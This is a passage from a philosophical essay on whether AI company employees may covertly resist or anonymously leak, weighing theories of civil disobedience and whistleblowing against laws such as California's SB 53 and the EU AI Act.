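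By this test, Edyvane and Kulenovic think Swartz may have been justified and Anonymous probably was not. Swartz wanted to give everyone access to research that taxpayers had largely paid for, and his plan would not have worked in the open. Anonymous wanted to punish PayPal, which it could have done by picketing the company's headquarters. They leave open whether another theory could defend Anonymous's attack.

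Swartz is a difficult case for this argument because he had plenty of standing. After the JSTOR affair, he became a leading figure in a lawful and successful campaign against an internet piracy bill. Edyvane and Kulenovic reply that people have always resisted on behalf of others, as white abolitionists did. They also reject the requirement that covert disruption be a last resort. In a democracy there is always another election or petition to try, so a strict requirement would forbid nearly all principled lawbreaking. They argue that covert disruption is justified because public protest against exclusion is powerless.

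That is too generous. Public protest can fail because nobody will listen or because people have listened and disagree, and Shklar's distinction supports covert disruption only in the first case. If failure alone justified disruption, anyone who lost an argument about copyright could claim to be correcting a fault in democracy. Edyvane and Kulenovic do require the practice being disrupted to be exclusionary, but they admit that it is controversial whether restricting access to journal articles excludes anybody from citizenship, and citizens are supposed to settle such questions together.

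Swartz's plan did have a safeguard, because it would have worked only if thousands of people had chosen to share the articles, and everyone could have seen the result. Edyvane and Kulenovic can therefore plausibly say that the public ultimately judges whether such disruption was justified. They compare it with the anthropologist James Scott's account of peasants who quietly slowed their work. One slow peasant made no difference, but many thousands could ruin a government's policy. But a person who can change the outcome alone doesn't need anybody to join her, and if nobody finds out, the public never judges her.

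### Answering for the act

Openness also lets people hold the lawbreaker to account, which may mean asking her to explain herself, answer objections, or pay for the damage. An anonymous lawbreaker can still publish her reasons and, as Lai points out, hear what the public thinks of her. She may even be able to answer questions through a channel that hides her name. But no court can order her to pay for the damage while she remains anonymous.

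How much an activist's anonymity matters depends on whom she harms. When Earth First! drove metal stakes into trees, its warnings and yellow ribbons made injuries less likely, but a sawmill worker injured by an undiscovered stake would not have known whom to sue. The activists would have owed him compensation, however sincere they were and whatever their attitude to the law, and their anonymity would have kept him from getting it. An anonymous leaker who reveals a crime and harms nobody except those responsible is much less blameworthy.

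The lawbreaker can promise to come forward later, and some people do, as Smart's activists show. But a late confession is more useful to historians than to anyone who needed compensation at the time. The burglars who exposed COINTELPRO stayed hidden so long that most of the officials who might have wanted to question them had presumably retired.

A saboteur has obligations to an injured bystander even when the people who enforce accountability are corrupt or unjust, because the bystander did not appoint them. One could object that accountability is worth little under such people, and that is a good reason for Seale not to cooperate with his judge, but it does not remove the saboteur's obligations to the bystander.

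### Does incivility backfire?

Many critics of uncivil disobedience say that it doesn't work. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, 106 of them nonviolent. According to Delmas's chapter in Schwartzberg's volume, they found that nonviolent campaigns of significant size were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Two common explanations are that more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign and that the security forces are more likely to change sides.

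The study covered only campaigns to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, not attempts to change a single law or a company's conduct. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge that their data leave out nonviolent campaigns that the authorities crushed at the start, because the press seldom reports them. This omission could make nonviolence look more successful than it is. They also counted as nonviolent some movements that had violent elements, such as the one against apartheid in South Africa. More recently, Chenoweth found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen steeply since 2006, even though there were more of them.

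Other findings are mixed. Delmas, in *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, reports research in which violence, even in self-defence, tended to reduce turnout and increase sympathy for the movement's opponents. She also cites studies of the "radical flank effect", the influence of a movement's militants on the success of its moderates, which found that militants sometimes help and sometimes hurt. The philosopher Avia Pasternak says the evidence for nonviolence is less conclusive when the protesters belong to an oppressed minority, such as prisoners or undocumented migrants.

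After Occupy Central failed, Hong Kong's protesters were much less civil in 2019, and one of them wrote on a wall of the legislature, "It was you who taught me that peaceful marches are useless." But the 2019 movement failed too, and the authorities used its violence to justify mass arrests.

All this research is about violent and nonviolent protest, and none of it compares open acts with covert ones. Delmas rightly complains that theorists apply the results to every kind of uncivil disobedience, including nonviolent kinds. She points out that Deep Throat's anonymity did not turn the public against the *Washington Post* or make it sympathise with President Nixon. She adds that knowing some doctors secretly provide illegal abortions does not make people abandon the cause of reproductive rights.

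These examples show that secrecy need not alienate people, but they are hand-picked, and both involve someone who gave the public or a patient something of value. They are weak evidence of how people would react to learning that an engineer had secretly damaged a product they relied on. That reaction might be much worse, but there seems to be no good evidence either way.

The explanation for Chenoweth and Stephan's result may be relevant even if the numbers are not. If peaceful campaigns succeed partly because many people join them, a secret act gives up that advantage even when it harms nobody, because people cannot join something they do not know about. This matters to someone who hopes to change a policy, but not to someone secretly helping a migrant across a border.

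Delmas also suspects that the belief that incivility backfires is partly self-fulfilling. Observers stay away from an uncivil movement because they expect it to put other people off, and so the movement fails. This may be true, but today's activists still have to consider whether the public will turn against them, even if the reason is unfair.

### Damage to civic bonds

Even an effective act might damage the relations between citizens. Rawls thinks that people in a reasonably just society have a duty of civility, which includes accepting some defects in their institutions and not exploiting those defects. This restraint maintains their trust in one another. Philosophers sometimes call the resulting relationship "civic friendship".

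Delmas doubts that government leaks do much harm to civic friendship. She also argues that damaging it is sometimes justified, when the state publicly promises everyone equal status but fails to deliver this to some people, and the majority does not recognise the failure as an injustice. Members of the majority may then believe they are on good terms with everybody, even though the friendship is an illusion for the minority. A riot or an angry protest can force the majority to see this. Delmas thinks such acts can be worthwhile even when they change nothing, because they express justified anger and show solidarity with others in the same position.

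Hooker, too, thinks protest can be valuable to Black citizens as a way to express anger and pain, whether or not white citizens listen. But she warns that the authorities may respond to Black incivility with disproportionate violence. This risk gives protesters one reason to cover their faces.

This defence applies to incivility that people can see. A hidden slowdown doesn't show anyone that civic friendship is an illusion, and it expresses anger only to the person doing it. If people later discover it, it may also damage trust in the way Sepe feared lying would, a danger Delmas's reply doesn't address.

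### Which functions can a covert act serve?

The five functions are easiest to tell apart when we separate anonymous acts that the public knows about from acts that are hidden altogether. The judgments in this table are inferences from the arguments above, and there will be exceptions.

| Function | Only the author is hidden | The act is hidden too |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the public | Yes, through documents or a statement | Only if she reveals it later |
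| Showing sincerity | Partly, if others can see that she had little to gain | No |
| Showing fidelity to law | Partly, through restraint and the nature of the complaint | No, though the act may still serve the law |
| Respecting others as equals | Yes, if she informs people and leaves the decision to them | Rarely, since she usually decides for them |
| Being held to account | She can explain herself, but nobody can make her pay | No |

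An anonymous leaker can therefore do much of what Rawls wanted from an open protester, and she can do better at giving citizens information they need for their own decisions. But her anonymity keeps people she harms from holding her liable, so she has a strong reason to avoid harming anyone who might later need to find her.

Hidden slowdowns and sabotage are much harder to defend in these terms. An employee who came forward later would convey her message and accept some accountability, but she would still have taken the decision away from other people.

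But the people who hid fugitive slaves did almost none of these five things at the time, and hardly anyone now thinks they acted wrongly. They did not need to show that they were sincere or respected the law, because the people they hid were in obvious danger and had a right to be free. Someone who acts in complete secrecy needs a justification of that kind, strong enough without the public's help.

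## Whether theories about the state apply to a private employer

Philosophers developed the main theories of disobedience for cases in which people defy a state, as those who hid fugitive slaves did. An engineer who secretly opposes her employer may break no law, and the managers she defies hold no public office. Rawls limits his theory to disobedience against "legitimately established democratic authority" and says that it covers other kinds of dissent only incidentally. Delmas counts opposition to a corporation as resistance, but her detailed accounts of covert lawbreaking are about governments, so anyone who applies them to an AI company is going further than she does.

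### What an employee might breach

Foster's *Whistleblowing* considers AI company staff who believe that their employer's work threatens humanity. It asks whether Jesus's advice to render to Caesar what is Caesar's means that Christians must avoid crimes, which are offences against the state, but may break private obligations such as an employment contract. Foster's instinct is that it does. He hesitates because much employment law comes from Parliament, and because a chief executive may in practice be more of a Caesar than the government is.

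Someone who doesn't share Foster's religion can make a similar distinction, because philosophers who write about disobedience are mostly thinking of public law. The table gives the usual position, which varies by country.

| What she breaches | Usual legal position | Is it disobedience to law? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace rules | The employer may discipline or dismiss her | No |
| Her contract, including a promise of confidentiality | The employer may sue her | Only in a weak sense |
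| Trade-secret law | The employer may sue, and some takings are crimes | Yes |
| Computer-access law | Breaking into systems or deliberately damaging them is generally a crime | Yes |
| Her colleagues' trust | No legal consequence | No, though it may be a serious wrong |

An employee who secretly slows her work will usually breach only her contract and her colleagues' trust, while one who damages the company's software will probably commit a crime. The legal status of disclosure is less clear. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not broken the main federal computer-access law, so an employee who copies files she is allowed to open has not necessarily broken it either. Federal trade-secret law protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official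 or a lawyer, but not people who go to a newspaper or report a danger that is legal.

Whether breaking a contract is disobedience depends on what a contract obliges people to do. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it obliges them either to do what they agreed or to pay damages. On his view, an employee who breaks her contract and compensates the company has not disobeyed anything. But the company cannot collect damages from someone it cannot identify, so this defence is not available to an employee who stays hidden.

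The criminal law can also be more forgiving than an employer. Foster describes a case in England in which a judge sentenced five Extinction Rebellion activists for damaging a bank's premises. The judge spoke of a "social compact", under which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept their penalties, and the courts consider their motives in sentencing. Employers have made no such compact with their staff, which gives a conscientious employee more reason to hide. But if she commits a crime in secret, she gives up her claim to the courts' leniency.

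### Managers have no mandate from voters

According to Delmas, leaking state secrets is presumptively wrong because citizens have decided together who controls them. An employee who exposes an AI company's secrets does not take over a power that voters gave to somebody else, because citizens have not decided together who should run the company.

American law treats corporate whistleblowing differently from leaking classified information. Delmas points out that corporate whistleblowers usually report to the authorities, who in theory consider their help important for enforcing the law. The government pays some of them a share of the money they save it. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who reported financial misconduct, received $104 million. By contrast, officials often treat people who leak classified information as enemies of the state.

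A company has an indirect mandate, because elected legislators wrote the property and contract law under which its managers give orders. But the legislators only gave the managers the right to run the business. They did not judge its products to be safe.

A company may also endanger people who have never bought its products and own none of its shares. Its managers are then already putting their own judgment above the public's, which weakens the complaint that an engineer who resists covertly treats her judgment as worth more than everyone else's. But this does not answer the complaint, because the public has not authorised her either and has no more say if she secretly replaces the managers' decision with her own.

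Outsiders often cannot see the evidence either. People who live below a dam can hire an engineer to inspect it, but the results of a company's internal safety tests may exist only on its own servers. This is a good reason to disclose the results, but it gives almost no support to sabotage, because sabotage leaves outsiders no better informed.

### Walzer and the sit-down strikes

In a 1969 essay, the political theorist Michael Walzer extended the theory of civil disobedience to companies by defending the car workers who occupied General Motors plants in 1936 and 1937 to make the company recognise their union. Scheuerman (2024), in *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins*, explains that Walzer thought liberal theories assumed a democratic setting, and General Motors was not democratic. Walzer compared the strikers to people who protest illegally under an authoritarian government, except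 that the strikers challenged the company and not the democratic state. According to a Harvard Crimson review of his book *Obligations*, he wanted the state to accept "limited violence" of this sort if it was needed to force companies into collective bargaining.

Walzer considered the strikers civil because they met several conditions:

- they made a persuasive case that their working conditions were repressive;
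- they proposed new ways of making decisions at work, which showed that their aims were democratic;
- they had exhausted the formal channels;
- they kept coercion to a minimum, and their violence was mostly defensive;
- they said repeatedly that they were willing to negotiate.

An AI engineer would have trouble meeting the first condition, because the strikers objected to how General Motors treated them, whereas a well-paid engineer is more likely to object to what her company might do to other people. Extending the condition to cover unchecked power over the public seems to be in the spirit of Walzer's argument. The last condition is harder to adapt to covert resistance. General Motors could end the occupation by agreeing to bargain, but a company cannot negotiate with a saboteur it does not know about.

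The strikers also had the law partly on their side. The Wagner Act of 1935 had guaranteed workers the right to form unions, many companies were defying it, and many strikers thought their strikes were enforcing it. But in the *Fansteel* case of 1939, the Supreme Court allowed a company to refuse to take back sit-down strikers even though the company had itself broken the act. An employee whose company is violating a safety law could also claim to be enforcing the law, but one who objects to something legislators have left legal could not.

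*Fansteel* may also help to explain why liberal theory pays so little attention to employers. When Black students began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in 1960, segregationists cited the case against them. The students' lawyers answered that the sit-ins were free expression about equal rights, and distinguished them sharply from the factory occupations. Scheuerman argues that Rawls's theory mirrored this strategy, since Rawls treats civil disobedience as a kind of public speech and mostly confines it to violations of basic liberties, leaving out economic injustice. If Scheuerman is right, the theory's neglect of companies partly reflects what lawyers needed to win in court, and is weak evidence about whether employees may disobey.

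### The workplace as a private government

Elizabeth Anderson gives Walzer's comparison a more general basis in her book *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is a *private* government if the people under it have no standing to demand a say in how it treats them. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments, and some regulate what employees say and do in their own time. People often object that workers are free to leave. Anderson says this is like denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

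American law supports part of her description. According to OnLabor, the Constitution protects public employees who speak about matters of public concern, but it doesn't protect private employees who do so. Labour law protects some activity by private employees if it is closely enough connected to their own interests. An engineer may therefore have less protection when she complains that a product endangers the public than when she complains about her pay.

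If Anderson is right, a company cannot claim the kind of authority that a democratic state claims. But her complaint is about workers, and she wants them to have a greater voice. The Prindle Institute mentions cooperatives, and the simpler step of letting employees vote out their managers, as alternatives to autocratic workplaces. Neither would remove the danger to outsiders, because the staff of an AI company could vote overwhelmingly to risk everyone else's lives. An engineer who secretly resisted that vote would be overriding her colleagues as well as her managers.

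Some writers want companies themselves to break the law on principle when a government becomes authoritarian. *Corporate civil disobedience* (2025) argues that large companies are unlikely to meet the conditions for civil disobedience, because many of them are more or less authoritarian private governments.

### Consent, pay and resignation

Most people never consented to their state's authority, so consent is a weak basis for their duties to it. David Hume compared a poor man's supposed consent to his government with that of a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. An employee, however, signed a contract, so she may owe her company something that most citizens do not owe their government.

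How much an employee owes the company depends on what she knew when she was hired. If the company hid a danger from her then, it cannot plausibly say that she agreed to help conceal that danger. Her consent also affects only her own claims against the company, so she cannot agree on behalf of strangers to let the company endanger them.

An employee's salary matters most if she secretly works slowly. An employee who leaks one document and otherwise does her job has given the company most of what it paid for. One who only pretends to work accepts money each month for something she is not doing. She would still be deceiving the people who pay her if she gave the money to charity.

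Resigning would end both this deception and her contribution to the project, but it may not end her moral difficulty. OnLabor argues that technology workers may struggle to find a job that does not raise similar objections, because the problems exist across the industry. It concludes that their moral agency may depend on being able to raise concerns and press for changes together. This supports organising openly, but it does not show that someone who cannot find a better job would be justified in sabotaging her current one.

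A more relevant reply is that resigning may not reduce the danger. Someone else takes her job, she loses access to the evidence, and her promise of confidentiality usually still binds her. This is a good reply if she aims to prevent a disaster and not merely to avoid contributing to one. She would still have to explain why staying and deceiving everyone would do more good than resigning and then campaigning or giving evidence to legislators.

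### Promises and exclusionary reasons

Delmas considers a more ambitious argument for keeping secrets, which uses Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise to keep a friend's secret that would make a good story at a dinner. If your promise is exclusionary, you should not weigh the guests' amusement against your friend's embarrassment at all. Similarly, if an employee's duty of confidentiality is exclusionary, it is wrong for her even to compare the benefits of a leak with its harms.

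One answer is that a promise to do wrong need not be binding, and Delmas applies this to promises of silence. In her example, a mafioso in the television series *The Sopranos* would not be obliged to keep quiet about a murder his boss had committed just because he had promised.

Another answer comes from Raz's own theory, which allows exclusionary reasons to differ in scope. A confidentiality agreement could reasonably exclude from consideration an employee's grudges, her convenience, and perhaps her opinion that the industry ought to be more open. It is much harder to see how it could exclude the safety of people who were not party to it.

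A defender of secrecy could object that the exclusion is then useless, because the employee must weigh the danger to find out whether it is excluded. I think the defender can be partly right without winning the argument.

An employee who has promised to stay at her desk may leave it if the building is on fire, because she can notice the fire without weighing any arguments. To judge a disputed forecast, however, she has to weigh arguments that her agreement may have been meant to keep her from acting on alone. Exclusionary reasons therefore do little to protect a company that hides an obvious danger, and rather more to protect one whose experts disagree.

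### Brownlee on the purpose of a job

Some philosophers think the duties of a role deserve respect because valuable institutions depend on them. People might lose confidence in the courts or the army if judges and soldiers ignored formal duties they disagreed with. The argument can also apply to a company, but only to the extent that the company is worth protecting.

Brownlee replies with her *gap thesis*, which holds that the formal rules of a job have to be general and rigid, so they can never fully capture the moral responsibilities that give the job its point. Her *moral roles thesis* adds that when the rules and the responsibilities conflict, people ought to follow the responsibilities, other things being equal. Delmas summarises these claims without defending them. She relies instead on historical evidence that unquestioning obedience to formal roles is dangerous, and concludes only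 that breaking a duty of secrecy may sometimes be justified.

Brownlee's theses seem to fit some employees of an AI company better than others. Suppose a safety tester's formal duties are to complete her tests and keep the results confidential. Her job presumably exists so that somebody finds out about dangers and deals with them. If her managers suppress an alarming result, she can argue that disclosing it serves that purpose better than keeping quiet. A salesperson who came across the same result could not argue this so easily, though he might have other reasons to disclose it.

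The same argument counts against falsifying a test, which would both break the formal rules and defeat the purpose of the job.

### Preventing harm and avoiding complicity

Business ethicists have their own theories of when employees should speak out. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, distinguishes between reports made inside an organisation, to a supervisory authority and to the public, and says that public reports raise the most ethical questions. One is whether whistleblowing can ever be a duty, given how harshly organisations often treat whistleblowers.

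Richard De George argued in the 1980s that an employee can have a duty to go public when doing so would prevent serious harm. He thinks she may go public if her company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her immediate superior, and she has exhausted the other channels inside the company. She *must* go public if she also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

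Michael Davis objects in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this theory does not fit some of the best-known cases. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and, after it exploded, gave evidence to the official inquiry. By then he could not prevent the harm, yet most people regard him as a model whistleblower. Davis thinks the duty comes from complicity, so employees must reveal what they know when they correctly and justifiably believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.

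On Davis's theory, an employee's voluntary membership in the company helps make her responsible for its wrongs, and so is part of why she must speak. Resigning may not be enough, because the company can keep using what she has already built. The objection from consent instead treats her choice to join the company and take its money as a reason for loyalty.

Both theories are hard to apply when the risk is disputed. De George requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer, at least for disclosure to be a duty, and such evidence may not exist when experts disagree. Davis requires real wrongdoing, even if no harm has occurred, and it is unclear whether taking a lawful risk counts. Both theories also concern disclosure. An employee who secretly works badly may contribute less to the wrong, but she still hides it from the people who could stop it.

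Delmas (2014) argues in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption* that people have a duty to report conduct to the authorities only if it is genuinely wrong and the authorities have the will and the power to hold wrongdoers to account. If the authorities fail this test, people should tell the public, though she develops this point mainly for wrongdoing by governments. Her examples of whistleblowers also include Jeffrey Wigand, who revealed that the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had deliberately raised the nicotine in its cigarette smoke. A regulator with no power over lawful risks would fail Delmas's test, so an AI employee might have a reason to go directly to the public, provided that the risk is a genuine wrong.

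### Is a lawful catastrophic risk an injustice?

Suppose a company is lawfully building a system that some experts think has a small chance of killing a great many people and others think is harmless. An employee who opposes the project could call it an injustice, an emergency or a bad policy, and the label she chooses affects what she may do about it.

The company arguably commits an injustice by exposing people to danger without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, which is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social practice that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endanger others a little and gain a good deal from being able to travel. An AI project might not meet it if the danger fell on everybody and the profits went to a few. The company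 would reply that its products will benefit nearly everyone, and the disagreement would then be about the size of the risks and benefits.

If the project is unjust, Delmas's argument for a duty to resist applies to it, and covert resistance can be justified in principle if it passes Lai's tests of necessity and proportionality.

Calling the project an emergency would justify more, since rescuers need not wait for a vote, but emergencies usually involve a danger that is close and fairly obvious. An employee could try to appeal instead to the number of lives she would save on average. Suppose the system has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and her sabotage would reduce that chance by one part in a thousand. She would save an average of 80,000 lives, which sounds like an enormous rescue.

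The calculation proves too much, because with so many lives at stake, almost any guess about a tiny probability would make sabotage look like a duty. That includes a guess by someone who thought the delay would kill people by holding back new medicines. The calculation also assumes she knows whether her act will raise or lower the risk. If secretly damaging the system had an equally small chance of causing the accident she feared, the expected benefit would disappear. The Samaritan argument is more convincing if she has seen a test fail and knows the company will release the system tomorrow.

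If the project is only a bad policy, the employee should treat it as citizens treat other policies they oppose. She may campaign against it, refuse to work on it, or resign, but she should not obstruct it in secret. She might still be justified in disclosing evidence the public needs to debate it, as Delmas's conditions for leaking state secrets allow.

The dispute seems best described as a policy disagreement when the risk is public knowledge and informed people differ about it. But legislators may have left the conduct legal for different reasons, so its legality does not settle the matter. If they heard the evidence and decided against a new rule, the employee has lost a fair argument and should be very reluctant to get her way by stealth. If they have never considered the question, she can infer little from their silence about what the public would accept, though she can still ask them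 to consider it. If they did nothing because the company concealed its test results, she has no reason to defer to their inaction, and the natural remedy is to show them the results.

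## Anonymous disclosure at an AI company

Suppose an employee of an AI company in California has two documents. In one, the company's testers report that a new model gave expert-level help with making a biological weapon. In the other, a message to staff, a senior manager tells them to leave this result out of everything the company publishes. The company then released the model and described it as safe. The employee wants to report this anonymously and is choosing between contacting a regulator, contacting a journalist and posting publicly online.

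Delmas sets three conditions for leaking state secrets, concerning subject, lawful means and harm. These can also be used to judge the employee's options, though applying them to a company is an inference.

Delmas's conditions are also conditions for breaking the law. If the law lets the employee report anonymously to a regulator, doing so is not disobedience, and she needs only what anyone needs before making an accusation, such as decent evidence. The conditions apply when she considers telling someone the law does not allow her to tell, which may break trade-secret law as well as her contract.

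### Should the public know about the test?

If the documents mean what they seem to mean, the company is exposing people to a grave danger and misleading them about it. Those people would have a strong claim to know, so the case would easily meet the subject condition.

In California, the company has probably broken the law too. SB 53, a state law on the most powerful AI models, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading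 statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

The case would be weaker if the testers had used an early version of the model or a badly designed test, or if the company had fixed the fault before release. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes fixes based on an understanding of why a system behaved dangerously, which let developers prevent similar problems, from fixes that only stop the particular behaviour they found. He considers the second kind unacceptable when a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar problems remain. An employee who knows only that the model once failed a test should therefore find out what happened between the test and the release, or admit that she does not know.

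The subject condition also applies to each document separately. The public has no comparable claim to see training methods or plans for future products stored in the same folder.

### The Right to Warn letter

Under Delmas's second condition, a leaker should generally try lawful means unless those means seem useless. In 2024, some AI employees argued that they had no adequate lawful means.

On 4 June of that year, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Six of them were anonymous, of whom four worked at OpenAI and two had left it. Nobody who still worked there signed by name. The signatories, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, said that whistleblower laws focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

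- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not punish critics by withholding money or shares they had already earned;
- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

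The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. This is close to Delmas's second condition, except that the signatories were asking companies for permission that the people Delmas defended did not have.

They had reason to worry about retaliation. Saunders says that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they said anything negative about the company. El Touny (2026), in *Whistleblowing as a Shield*, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed embarrassment and confirmed that the company was removing the threat. She adds that the group behind the letter complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that July about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI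 insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" when the letter appeared, as The Decoder reported. The signatories evidently wanted more. Employees cannot verify that a hotline run for the company keeps them anonymous, or use it to take a concern to anyone outside.

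### Lawful channels in late 2026

Legislators have since met some of these demands. The table sets out the main rules that might help the employee.

| Rule | Whom it protects | For which disclosures | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | No guarantee |
| SB 53's additional protection | "Covered" employees, who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful, and violations of SB 53 | Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, but outside channels carry no guarantee |
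| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, and attempts to conceal them | The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but each country decides whether its own authorities must |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI, and dangers to which a company has failed to respond appropriately | The bill would forbid retaliation but not create an anonymous channel |

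Since the company in the example has probably broken SB 53, California law would protect any employee who reported this to the state's Attorney General, even if she were not on the safety team. If she counts as a covered employee, she can also use the company's anonymous channel. The law, as published on FindLaw, requires the company to update her monthly on its investigation. The company must also share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with those a report accuses.

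The EU's rules suit the example even better. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, covers information about "attempts to conceal" a breach, and the manager's message shows such an attempt. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the clause of the AI Act that extends the directive to breaches of that act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026. An employee who reports anonymously is still protected if someone later identifies her and retaliates.

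The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, also has an online reporting tool. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of such models, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can stay anonymous both when they submit documents and when they answer questions through a secure inbox. This kind of two-way contact made anonymous whistleblowers seem more credible in the experiment described earlier. The Commission has a separate channel for general complaints, which requires people to identify themselves, according to its *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

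The Californian employee could apparently use the AI Office's tool, but she might not get the directive's protection against retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, EU law must govern the professional relationship. An ordinary Californian employment contract would probably not qualify.

The American bill would give her federal protection. Six senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and it was still a bill in July 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but want Congress to change several parts. They object most strongly to the wording on a company's failure to respond appropriately, because an employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing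 to almost any response. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state laws such as SB 53, or researchers who work for outside organizations that test models for AI companies.

In a July 2024 letter to senators, OpenAI cited its Integrity Line as one way for staff to report anonymously. It published a whistleblowing policy that October, which Transformer describes as quite general, with little detail about the guarantees for employees who use it. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch, who founded a group that campaigns for such policies, wanted to know whether Anthropic would also publish figures on how often staff used its channels and what happened to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures.

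These policies matter less than they did before SB 53, because a large developer must now give its covered employees an anonymous channel regardless of its own policy. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that clearly met the definition of a large developer. The number has probably grown since, as companies train larger models.

### When is a lawful channel good enough?

Protected anonymous reporting makes an unlawful leak harder to justify because it gives the employee another way to get the danger addressed, at less risk to herself. This follows from Delmas's second condition and from Lai's requirement that disobedience be necessary. The argument applies only if she can reasonably trust the reporting channel, the channel covers her concern, and her report can lead to action.

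She has some reason to distrust the internal channels. LawAI warns that a company can often work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a small group may use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company to try. The law also lets a covered employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but it forbids retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for one with half a billion dollars in revenue, although she could also sue for damages. At OpenAI, reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company against her.

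LawAI says that Californian law lets her skip the internal channel and report to the authorities, so distrust of her employer is a reason to do that before going to the press. Before leaking, she would need a separate reason to distrust the authorities. One is that SB 53 does not require them to keep her name confidential. The directive does require this of European authorities, with exceptions for investigations and court proceedings.

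The channels are weakest when the conduct is dangerous but lawful. SB 53 covers some of it, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If the testers had instead found that the model helped people carry out cyberattacks, the definition would not cover it, because it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the EU, Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Saunders argued for protecting employees who warn of critical harms even when nobody has broken a law. SB 53 gives some people that protection, but not a contractor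 who finds the same report.

Even a report within the law's scope may achieve little. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change anything. In the example, the false statement gives the Attorney General grounds to act. In Europe, the AI Office began enforcing the AI Act in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has said it will acknowledge reports within seven working days and give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

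If the regulator reads the documents, questions the company and decides that the model is safe enough to stay on sale, she has had a fair hearing, even though the channel did not lead to the action she wanted. She might still be right about the model, but she can no longer say that lawful means were useless. She could say so if the regulator had ignored her or lacked the power to investigate.

The directive contains a legal version of Delmas's second condition. It protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities if nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public straight away if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or is unlikely to succeed. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have implemented this provision differently and often treat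 public disclosure as a last resort. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, and neither would the federal bill.

The same disclosure could be lawful for an employee in Europe and unlawful for her colleague in California. The moral reasons for and against it would be nearly the same, which suggests that the label "disobedience" should not matter much here. The Californian would also have to consider, as a reason against disclosure, whatever respect she owes the law she would be breaking.

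### The company's reasons for secrecy

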